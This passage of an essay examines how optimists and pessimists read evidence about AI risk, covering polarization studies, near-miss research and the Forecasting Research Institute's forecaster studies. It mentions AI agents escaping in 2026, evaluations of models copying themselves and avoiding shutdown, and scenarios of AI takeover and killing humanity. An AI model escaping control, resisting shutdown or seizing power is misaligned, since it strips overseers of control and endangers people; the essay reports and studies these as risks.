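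The warning looks better over a longer period. In 2024 OpenAI reported that it had shut down five covert influence campaigns that used its later models, though none had gained much of an audience. Clark, who had since moved to Anthropic, looked back at the episode that year and drew a comparison with investors, who may be right about what will happen but still have little chance of timing it correctly (Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). By then anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

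In April 2026 Anthropic gave only a small group access to its model Mythos, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said it wanted to give defenders time to strengthen their systems (Nolan 2026). The Decoder compares this with GPT-2 but finds the evidence much stronger for Mythos, which had already found thousands of flaws in operating systems and browsers. Anthropic later added guardrails and put the model on general sale. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, takes this as proof that the company had "played the media like a fiddle", as he thinks OpenAI did in 2019.

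The later release doesn't by itself show whether the company wanted time for flaws to be fixed or only wanted publicity, because it would have released the model after a delay in either case. Better evidence would be how many of the flaws software makers fixed in the meantime, and whether the guardrails stopped customers from looking for more.

### Two readings of the same studies

The best-known experiment on how people interpret evidence to suit their opinions is about the death penalty. In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and selected 24 who firmly supported capital punishment and 24 who firmly opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and the other finding that they don't. The students read one study's results, then its methods and some criticisms, and rated the study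 and how their own views had changed on scales from −8 to 8. Then they did the same for the other study.

Guess and Coppock (2020) reprint the results. Supporters of the death penalty thought the study that found deterrence was better conducted, by 3.1 points, and opponents preferred the other study by 1.8 points. After reading the same material, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favor of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it.

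After reading only a study's results, both groups reported moving toward its conclusion. Once they had also read the methods and criticisms, which gave them something to object to, supporters reported more support after either study and opponents reported less.

Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock repeated the procedure with 118 people in 2014 and found the same pattern. But they think the original design can't show that evidence pushes people apart, because every student read one study on each side, with no comparison group that read something else. In their larger experiment, they randomly assigned people to see different amounts of evidence for or against deterrence. Supporters and opponents both shifted their views in the direction of the evidence they saw.

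The students in the 1979 study also judged for themselves how much their views had changed, which people may do badly. Guess and Coppock report that no replication found polarization when researchers compared people's opinions before and after. Kuhn and Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), found that some people did become more extreme, but not many.

The finding that people judge a study partly by whether they like its conclusion has held up well. The evidence that reading studies with mixed results pushes people's views further apart is much weaker. If people respond to AI research in the same way, we should expect an optimist and a pessimist to argue about the quality of every new study, but still to move slightly in the same direction when the results are clear.

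### What people learn from a near miss

After a hurricane turns away at the last minute, some people may conclude that they were lucky and others that hurricanes are nothing to worry about. In a 2012 study, Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin distinguished two ways of seeing a near miss. People see a resilient near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and a vulnerable one as a disaster that almost happened.

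People who saw a near miss as a sign of resilience underestimated the danger next time and took more risks, according to a research summary that Schneier reproduces in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*. Seeing the near miss as a sign of vulnerability counteracted this effect. The pattern appeared in decisions about evacuating a house, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people with varying amounts of real expertise.

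In a later experiment, reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) asked people how they would respond to an approaching hurricane. Some first read about an earlier near miss that did no damage, some about one with conspicuous bad effects, and some about none. Those who read about the harmless near miss were the least likely to protect themselves, apparently because it made them more optimistic in general. In *Close encounters*, Dillon believes that near misses mostly change how bad people expect a disaster to be, rather than how likely they think it is.

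These choices were about imaginary storms, and the researchers could decide which details to mention. After a real near miss, the engineers who contained the failure will stress how well they responded, while the people who had warned of it will stress how close it came to disaster.

Tinsley and her colleagues treat the reassurance as a mistake. The risk consultant Peter Sandman (2014) thinks it can be rational, depending on what a person already knows. A safety engineer who knows roughly what fraction of near misses turn into accidents will expect more accidents when near misses increase. For a worker without that knowledge, each harmless near miss is evidence that near misses of that kind are usually harmless.

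Imagine two people in 1981 who thought there had been 5 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons from 1950 to 1980, then learned from the Pentagon's list that there had been 32, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. The first person is sure, from knowing how the bombs work, that each accident had a 1 in 100 chance of causing one. The second doesn't know the chance, so estimates it with Laplace's rule, which gives 1 in 7 after 5 harmless accidents and 1 in 34 after 32. Each person multiplies their figure by the number of accidents a year to estimate the yearly risk of an explosion.

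| What the person knows | Yearly risk of an accidental nuclear explosion, believing in 5 accidents | Yearly risk after learning of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Each accident has a 1 in 100 chance | 0.16% | 1.0% |
| Nothing about the chance | 2.3% | 3.0% |

The first person's estimate rises more than sixfold. The second person's barely changes, because the news that accidents were common came with the news that they were far less likely to end in an explosion. Neither has made a mistake. (The second person is more worried throughout, but only because Laplace's rule starts from such a gloomy assumption.)

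Nobody knows what fraction of AI near misses would turn into catastrophes. The escape of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 alarms someone who thinks a more capable system would have done the same with worse results, but to someone with no view about that, it is one more incident that people survived. The two could make progress by finding out how the agents escaped and what would have stopped a more capable system.

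### How the same evidence can push reasonable people apart

In 1991 the psychologist Scott Plous had supporters and opponents of nuclear power read identical accounts of a real breakdown that operators had safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and opponents more certain that it was not. Three Mile Island, a reactor accident in Pennsylvania in 1979, had the same effect on a larger scale. According to Sandman, the public saw a serious accident, while the industry saw proof of how safe nuclear power was, because very little radiation escaped and nobody died.

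*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that people can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence without being biased. Its simplest example is an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Alice and Bob glance at the board and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and Bob thinks Jones is, so Alice concludes that Smith is the better player and Bob concludes that Jones is.

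Plous's readers may likewise have made different assumptions about what a breakdown means. Suppose two readers, Anna and Ben, agree on all the probabilities in this table, which gives the chance that a plant will have a contained breakdown in a given year:

| | If breakdowns are routine | If good plants rarely break down |
|---|---|---|
| Safe plant | 60% | 10% |
| Unsafe plant | 20% | 50% |

A contained breakdown at a plant reassures people who think breakdowns are routine at every plant, because an unsafe plant would let more of them get out of hand. It alarms people who think good plants rarely break down, since they take any breakdown as a bad sign.

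Anna is 90% sure that breakdowns are routine and 70% sure that the plant is safe. For her, the probability of a contained breakdown is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% = 55% if the plant is safe, and 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 50% = 23% if it is unsafe. The likelihood ratio is 55/23, or about 2.4 in favor of safety. When she reads about the breakdown, her probability that the plant is safe rises from 70% to about 85%.

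Ben thinks there is only a 10% chance that breakdowns are routine and a 30% chance that the plant is safe. By the same calculation, the probability of the evidence is 15% if the plant is safe and 47% if it isn't. His likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.32, which lowers his estimate that the plant is safe from 30% to about 12%. The gap between the two people's estimates has grown from 40 percentage points to 73, although both followed the rules of probability exactly.

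Anna and Ben moved in opposite directions because of their assumptions about breakdowns, not their opinions about the plant. If both had started at 50%, Anna would still have gone up to about 71% and Ben down to about 24%. If they had both thought it equally likely that breakdowns are routine or rare in good plants, the likelihood ratio would have been 1, and the news would not have changed their estimates of the plant's safety.

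Jern and colleagues prove that this can't happen without such an extra assumption. If two people agree on how probable the evidence is when a claim is true and when it is false, the evidence must move their beliefs in the same direction. When the researchers chose the probabilities at random for situations with a suitable third factor, people's beliefs moved apart in about 5% to 12% of trials.

Jern and colleagues also show how the students in the death penalty experiment may have been reasoning soundly. Suppose a supporter is 80% sure that executions deter murder, but thinks most experts disagree and that researchers tend to find what they expect. Contradictory results then suggest that the experts are wrong, because if they were right, their expectations and the facts would both push the results the same way. With Jern and colleagues' numbers, one study on each side should raise the supporter's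 80% to about 88%. An opponent who thinks most experts favor deterrence should move just as far the other way. Nobody knows whether the students thought like this, and Jern and colleagues don't claim that they did.

To test whether people reason this way, researchers gave 417 people a medical puzzle in which two test results contradicted each other. Everyone saw the same chart of how common each disease was, but the tests pointed to different diseases for different people, so the results should have made some more confident in their first diagnosis and others less. When the researchers pointed out that the two tests couldn't both be right, 43% of the people who should have become more confident did so, compared with 22% of a control group. Without the reminder, people who should have become more confident most often became less confident. People use background information in roughly the right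 way, but many individuals get it wrong.

### Telling bias from a disagreement about causes

A person who reads evidence honestly must be prepared for it to count against their view. Anna's estimate rises to 85% if the plant has a contained breakdown, so it has to fall if the year passes without one, to about 58% according to the same table. If she would also have treated a quiet year as further proof of safety, she had made up her mind in advance.

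This applies to whole groups as well as to single events. In standard probability theory, people's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates they expect to have later. The philosopher Kevin Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, points out that predictable polarization therefore breaks the standard rules, whatever background beliefs people hold. Someone who joins a company full of optimists, or a research group full of pessimists, can often predict which way their opinion will drift over the next few years. On the standard view, they should either change their mind now or discount what they will hear. (Dorst himself thinks that such drift can be rational, and that the standard assumptions are too strict.)

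People may also judge different episodes by different rules. Someone may dismiss the year 2000 bug because nothing much happened, then cite nuclear near misses as proof of danger although no bomb went off. This could be bias, or they could believe that repairs made little difference in the first case and luck mattered a great deal in the second. If they believe that, they should be able to give evidence, such as the computers in Italy that nobody fixed and the switch at Goldsboro. An optimist who credits good engineering for the safety record of nuclear weapons but calls the year 2000 repairs a waste should also be able to explain the difference.

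A disagreement about causes is more likely to be real if both people can name a fact that would change their interpretation. People who argue about the year 2000 bug can compare repaired computers with unrepaired ones, and people who argue about Mythos can ask how many flaws were fixed. There is less to investigate about the printing press, because many people who argue about it agree on its effects but disagree about how to weigh the people who died in 1630 against those who were reading in 1830. More historical evidence won't settle that disagreement, which can continue even if neither side is biased.

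## What happened when skeptical and concerned forecasters worked together?

Some optimists and pessimists about AI have tried to name the facts that would change their minds. In 2022 and again in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought the two sides together to debate the risk. Neither side changed its views much. In the second study, the institute examined in detail why they disagreed and found that it was partly because they started from different views of history.

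### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They answered questions ranging from the price of hydrogen in 2024 to whether humanity would survive to 2100. The organizers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts.

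| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 2.13% | 12% |

The experts in the last two rows specialized in AI. Experts were more worried than superforecasters about every danger, but the difference was much greater for AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views.

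Critics thought the tournament was a poor test of whether the two sides could persuade each other. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months of discussion, which also covered a dozen other topics, was too short for them to absorb those arguments. Peter McCluskey, who took part, didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Others said that discussion within the teams had tapered off over time. If the critics were right, a longer argument about AI alone, with better-informed pessimists, should have brought the two sides closer.

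### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up that tested this through an adversarial collaboration. In this method, people who disagree work together to find out why, and try to agree in advance on what evidence should change each person's view.

The researchers recruited 11 skeptics and 11 "concerned" participants, whom this report calls pessimists. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts. In the tournament, all 11 had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. The researchers expected everyone in this group to put the risk above 10%, but two started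 below that.

The skeptical and concerned forecasters spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 debating whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The skeptics read a series of essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy and questioned outside experts, including some from DeepMind. Both groups argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarize the other's position.

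The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Even these small changes had little to do with the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

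Two of the changes involved history. A concerned participant had relied on what happened to other human species after *Homo sapiens* appeared. They found evidence that the record was less bleak than they had thought, and lowered their forecast from 22.9% to 17.5%. A skeptic raised theirs from 0.4% to 1.1%, partly because they worried about a period when AI would be gaining control over people but would not yet be clearly superior. The skeptic compared this to the "Thucydides Trap", the idea that a rising power and an established one tend to go to war, as Athens and Sparta did.

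These are only two people out of 22, and both were explaining their own reasoning. But the first case is good evidence that some people base their opinion on a precedent. Someone who used the comparison only to defend a settled opinion would have kept the estimate and looked for another precedent.

The two sides seem to have understood each other. In a survey at the end, each group listed the best arguments for both positions, and its account of the other side's case closely matched what the other side had written. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied with the concerned group, and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the skeptics. (Some people still complained that the other side had misunderstood them.)

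It is not unusual for such a project to leave most opinions intact. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their academic opponents, found that about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Many of those scholars had run new studies together, whereas the AI forecasters mostly exchanged arguments, which gave them less reason to change their minds.

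The median skeptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for only 31, partly because the skeptics had extra reading and partly because they chose to spend longer on their forecasts. Eighty hours is enough to learn the case for AI risk, so unfamiliarity with it probably doesn't explain why the skeptics hardly changed their forecasts. It is less clear how the concerned group would have responded to another 50 hours of the skeptics' case.

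With 11 people on each side, one or two unusual participants can shift a group's median. Because the researchers chose people who disagreed strongly, the gap between the groups doesn't indicate how common either view is. The groups differed in profession as well as opinion, so it is hard to tell whether a habit of thought is typical of AI skeptics or of superforecasters in general. Only two of the skeptics were experts, so the study provides little evidence about how AI researchers who dismiss the danger would respond to the same treatment.

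### Slow change and cleverer species

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the two groups had different starting points. The skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid end to humanity unlikely. The concerned group began by observing that less intelligent species have often gone extinct because a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did when humans reached most continents.

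This fits the pattern among prominent optimists and pessimists, but these participants had no famous comparison to defend. However, the researchers were summarizing what they had noticed in the discussions and didn't count who used which precedent. Participants also mentioned the Industrial Revolution, the growth that followed earlier inventions, and the year 2000 bug.

The skeptics had many examples of slow change. One, given the alias Blake, pointed out that people often expect old technologies to disappear sooner than they do, because they underestimate how attached users are to them. Others thought AI might progress like self-driving cars, which could handle most situations long before they could handle the rest. Some expected AI to remain a tool with effects like those of the internet.

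Blake also objected to the comparison with other species. People kill cockroaches in their homes, he wrote, but nobody has tried to hunt down every cockroach on Earth, most of which live far from people. He thought it took "a leap of (misanthropic) faith" to believe that humanity would go to such trouble. By analogy, an AI that found people annoying would have no reason to hunt down the last of them in the mountains.

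The cockroach analogy is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks an AI would want people dead for its own sake. But most species that humans have wiped out died because people wanted meat or farmland, not because people set out to exterminate them. Several concerned participants feared something similar. One, called Riley, expected a misaligned AI to kill people partly as a side effect of seizing energy and building on a huge scale. Cockroaches survive because they breed quickly and do well in human buildings, so they are a good precedent for people only if people could live as easily in whatever an AI builds.

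The groups also reasoned differently about long chains of events. A concerned participant called Teshi described the skeptics' method as "default-success". The skeptics listed the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplied the probabilities. Teshi's side used "default-failure", listing the things that would have to go right for humanity to survive.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the estimate depends on whether extinction or survival is assumed to require several things to happen. If extinction requires four separate failures, each with a 20% chance, its probability is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If survival instead requires three separate successes, each with a 90% chance, its probability is 0.9³, or about 73%, which leaves a 27% chance of extinction. Neither set of assumptions looks extreme, but the resulting extinction risks are close to the two groups'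 medians.

Both calculations are valid if their assumptions are true, but both assume the steps are independent, and a society that fails at one safeguard may well fail at the next. They also differ over what happens if nobody does anything special. Forecasters who think the world usually changes slowly expect humanity to survive unless a great deal goes wrong, while those who think cleverer species usually displace others expect it not to survive unless a great deal goes right.

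Some concerned participants thought AI would change the world so much that base rates were little help, a view that is hard to reconcile with relying on the extinction of the mammoths. One of them, called Wesley, concluded more modestly that nobody should start out extremely confident, because different reference classes suggest different probabilities.

This is a fair challenge to the skeptics. Suppose someone thinks there is only a 1% chance that the large mammals are the right comparison, but an 80% chance of extinction if they are. That alone makes the risk 0.8%, several times the median skeptic's estimate. A skeptic can reply that the comparison doesn't show when the extinction would happen, and that it won't apply until long after 2100.

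### Which questions would change their minds?

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the long-term risk. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions to forecast in about ten minutes each and four to forecast in about an hour each. Nearly all would have answers by the end of 2030. For each question, participants estimated the probability that the answer would be yes, and the probability of an existential catastrophe if it was.

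The researchers ranked the questions by two measures. A question's value of information is how much a person should expect its answer to change their own estimate. Its value of discrimination is how much less two people should expect to disagree once they both know the answer, and is negative if they should expect to disagree more.

The question that did most to reduce disagreement concerned METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. It asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The researchers illustrate it with Blake and a concerned participant called Yael:

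| Probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Now | If METR says yes | If not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (skeptic) | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

Blake gave yes a 15% probability and Yael gave it 31.5%. The researchers combine these by taking the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are 0.15/0.85, or about 0.176, and 0.315/0.685, or about 0.460. The square root of their product is about 0.285, which corresponds to a probability of about 22%. So the pair have a 22% chance of ending up 30.3 points apart and a 78% chance of ending up 19.2 points apart.

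A simple weighted average of the two gaps is about 21.7 points. The researchers didn't use this because it ignores ratios, and they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. They ask instead how much each person would gain, under a standard logarithmic rule for scoring forecasts, by switching to the other's estimate if the other is right. For two people with estimates *a* and *b*, the two gains add up to

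*D* = (*a* − *b*) × log₁₀[*a*(1 − *b*) ÷ *b*(1 − *a*)]

For Blake and Yael, *D* is now 0.493. It would rise to 0.696 after a yes and fall to 0.401 after a no, so its expected value is 0.466. The value of discrimination is the difference between 0.493 and 0.466, about 0.026, or 5.35% of their present disagreement. Reducing the original 22.7 points by 5.35% gives the 21.48 points that Rosenberg and colleagues report.

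This is a small improvement for the best question anyone could find. The expected gap shrinks because the likelier answer is no, which would reassure Yael a little, while Blake's estimate would barely change whatever METR says. A yes would make both of them more worried and widen the gap.

On this measure, a question can reduce two people's expected disagreement, and so be a good crux, only if they forecast its answer differently. If Blake and Yael agreed on the probability of a yes, neither could expect the answer to bring them closer, because their current estimates already allow for both answers. On this question, the median probability of a yes was 1% among the skeptics and 25% among the concerned.

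As of December 2026, the question remains open for another four years. The escape of OpenAI's agents that summer doesn't settle it by itself, because the answer is yes only if evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

A yes answer would matter more to most skeptics than to Blake. The median skeptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. Skeptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments about AI seeking power, but many said they would respond to a demonstration. Two concerned participants would become much less worried after a yes. One of them, Ume, would drop from 60% to 3%, reasoning that if an AI showed such abilities to its testers, people had probably already aligned it.

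The skeptics' low estimates also limit how much they can expect any crux to change their forecasts. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already amounts to 0.1%. A question that seems useless to a skeptic may therefore be a good question about something the skeptic considers very unlikely.

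Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics' question was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put extinction from AI at 5% or more by 2030. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. If at least three did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median skeptic's wouldn't change. This question was the most likely to push the two groups further apart.

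If people whose judgment you trust change their minds, they have probably seen evidence that would convince you too, so the researchers don't think changing your mind in response would simply be following the crowd. But the two groups trusted different people, so news that one side would find decisive might mean little to the other.

Economic growth was a poor crux too. Whether American growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 made no difference to the median member of either group. Whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070 mattered to the concerned group. They gave it a median probability of 43%, against 2% among the skeptics, and the two groups' ranges didn't overlap. But participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, because it would require very powerful AI. Eight thought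 it would make catastrophe less likely, mostly because it would show that people could control such AI, and four saw no effect. Persuading people that AI will transform the economy may therefore do nothing to settle whether it is dangerous.

None of the 37 questions was about the past. This is odd, since the groups started from different readings of history, and one participant had lowered their estimate by more than five points after learning about extinct humans. Perhaps nobody expected new historical evidence by 2030. Or perhaps participants thought they disagreed about whether the precedents applied to AI, which new discoveries about the past could not settle.

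The rankings are rough. When the researchers drew random samples from their participants to test the effect of chance, the order of most questions below the top few changed easily. Quick forecasts could also differ greatly from careful ones. In the ten-minute version, the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37% if two deadly AI incidents of growing size occurred by 2030. In the hour-long version, the figure was 17%, below the group's starting estimate. People may also be poor at predicting what will change their minds. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet some lowered their estimates during the project because of political attention to AI.

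### The next thousand years

The two groups agreed much more when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider range of disasters. At a participant's suggestion, they asked about severe outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in typical well-being below 4 on a 0-to-10 scale. The median skeptic gave a 30% chance of at least one of these outcomes, and the median concerned participant gave 40%.

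| When the first severe outcome happens | Median skeptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(The medians for the separate periods don't have to add up to the total, because they can come from different people.)

The gap is smaller because the forecasts cover a wider range of disasters and a longer period, and the wider range seems to account for more of the difference. The concerned group's final median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the skeptics'. Counting all the severe outcomes by the same deadline, it was less than five times as high. Also extending the deadline to a thousand years reduced it to one and a third times. So the skeptics were much more worried about AI than their 0.12% for existential catastrophe suggests.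 One of them called a 1% risk high, and another thought a 1% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, a reader objected to the focus on extinction for a similar reason. The reader broadly shared the concerned group's probabilities for extremely bad outcomes, but thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as such outcomes in general. Their answer to the study's main question would therefore greatly understate how worried they are.

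Both groups also thought powerful AI was likely by 2100. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would by then outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the groups disagreed widely about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median estimate was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

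This question is close to the gorilla problem, and most skeptics accepted that something like it would eventually happen, although three of the 11 answered "never". They differed from the concerned group mainly in expecting it four centuries later. Some participants didn't regard it as a bad outcome, since people might hand over power willingly or gradually merge with their machines. The two groups' starting points are therefore compatible, because someone can believe both that a more capable species tends to take over and that large changes take a long time.

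The skeptics gave several reasons for the long delay. Some important tasks might need people long after AI could do the other 95%. Robots might lag behind software, and an AI would need physical abilities to take control of resources. Powerful AI might also not be widely used, either because society decides against it or because it is too expensive. The median skeptic gave this a 20% chance by 2100, compared with 4% in the concerned group. All these reasons depend on how AI develops and how people respond to it, so evidence about AI could confirm or weaken them well before 2450.

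### Whose forecasts came true?

In September 2025, three years after the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared short-term forecasts with outcomes on 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three standard tests of language models and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students.

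| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts had given each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. The four results are far from independent, because the same improvements in language models led to all of them, so together they probably support the experts' view of AI progress not much more than one such result would. If they were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence for that view. The results also show only that AI advanced quickly, and someone can expect rapid progress without expecting a catastrophe.

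Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 0.01 million metric tons that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts' forecasts were less accurate on both questions, so their better results on AI may partly reflect a general tendency to expect fast change.

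Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups did not beat two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, and there is weak evidence that it beat the assumption of no change, but it didn't beat the trend.

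The skeptics' belief that the world usually changes slowly looks accurate on most of these questions, but not on the ones about AI. Skeptics can say that assuming no change beat most of the individual experts, while concerned participants can say that the dispute is about AI, where expecting slow change failed.

The Institute also found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their estimates of any of the risks by 2100, so the results give no reason to trust either side more about extinction. This is a weak test, because accuracy across questions about hydrogen, nuclear weapons and language models may have little to do with judgment about AI. It also covers only forecasts about the first three years of a period that runs to 2100.

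## What does each comparison predict for the next few years?

A good comparison should have consequences that people can check soon, as well as long-range ones, since nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet. Turning a comparison such as "AI is like electricity" into a forecast requires naming the mechanism that produced the past outcome, finding its counterpart in AI, choosing something measurable that the mechanism would affect, setting a date, and giving a probability.

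### From the electric factory to a forecast

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David, who found that dynamos (electric generators) were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years afterwards.

*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains the delay. In a steam-powered factory, an engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. Many owners who bought electric motors used them to turn sections of the old shafts, which saved some energy but kept the old layout. The large savings came when each machine had its own motor. Builders could then put the whole factory on one floor, use lighter walls because there were no shafts to hold up, and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Materials moved faster,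 and managers could alter one department without stopping the rest of the plant.

Few owners would tear down a working factory to get these savings. They built new ones in the 1920s, when investment was booming and regional utilities had made power cheaper. Labor had also become expensive. The United States had ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. For about thirty years, manufacturing output had grown less than 1% a year faster than the labor and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929 the difference was more than 5% a year, and it increased in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

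Steam was also slow to bring gains. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that they came only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his engine (cited in IMF 2025).

In this comparison, a new technology brings benefits only after people reorganize their work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor liken the old factory to an organization's habits, procedures and legal duties. They distinguish three stages: inventing an AI method, building products with it, and the slow process of changing how people work. They think each stage has its own speed limit, especially where mistakes can do serious harm. For example, the health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a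 doctor who hasn't yet noticed the disease.

Output per hour of work across the economy is a better measure than benchmarks, because it rises only if people have changed how they work. Benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems, measure only the first stage.

A date is harder to derive. Forty years from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 would be 2062, but several causes of the original delay are weaker now. AI is already cheap to try, and a firm can replace software without pulling down a building. AI may also help people plan the reorganization, which a dynamo could not. Suppose these differences cut the delay to between ten and fifteen years. The forecast might then be that American output per hour will grow by less than 4% a year on average from 2027 through 2030. Someone who trusts the comparison could give that a 95% probability. (These numbers are only an illustration.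 Narayanan and Kapoor say they have not tried to quantify probabilities.)

The date matters because the electricity comparison also predicts a surge. Without a date, a believer could explain slow growth as the delay and fast growth as the payoff, so no result would count against the comparison.

Comparisons with different inventions also suggest different forecasts. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, ask whether AI is more like the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until most people had one. The dynamo kept leading to new ways of working, so its effect lasted longer. The microscope sped up research, and an AI that did the same for AI research could improve much faster than the dynamo did.

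### From a cleverer species to a forecast

The comparison with gorillas doesn't predict when AI might displace humans. Most of the skeptics in the 2023 forecasting study expected this to happen eventually, but not for about four centuries. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others published in April 2025, adds a reason to expect it much sooner.

Humans overtook other species by building up knowledge and technology far faster than those species could adapt. In *AI 2027*, AI that does AI research plays the same role. A fictional company, OpenBrain, trains systems that are especially good at this research and uses them to build better ones. It goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In one of the scenario's two endings, the company keeps racing and the AIs kill nearly everyone. In the other, it slows down in time to keep control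 of them.

The AI Futures Project now prefers to measure "coding uplift", meaning how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses this measure to predict when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

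An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they assume that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If the uplift is *u* now, if *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months, and if an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of *U*, the wait in months is

*d* × log₂[(*U* − 1) ÷ (*u* − 1)]

In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated *u* = 2, *d* = 5 and *U* = 20. The wait is then 5 × log₂19, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

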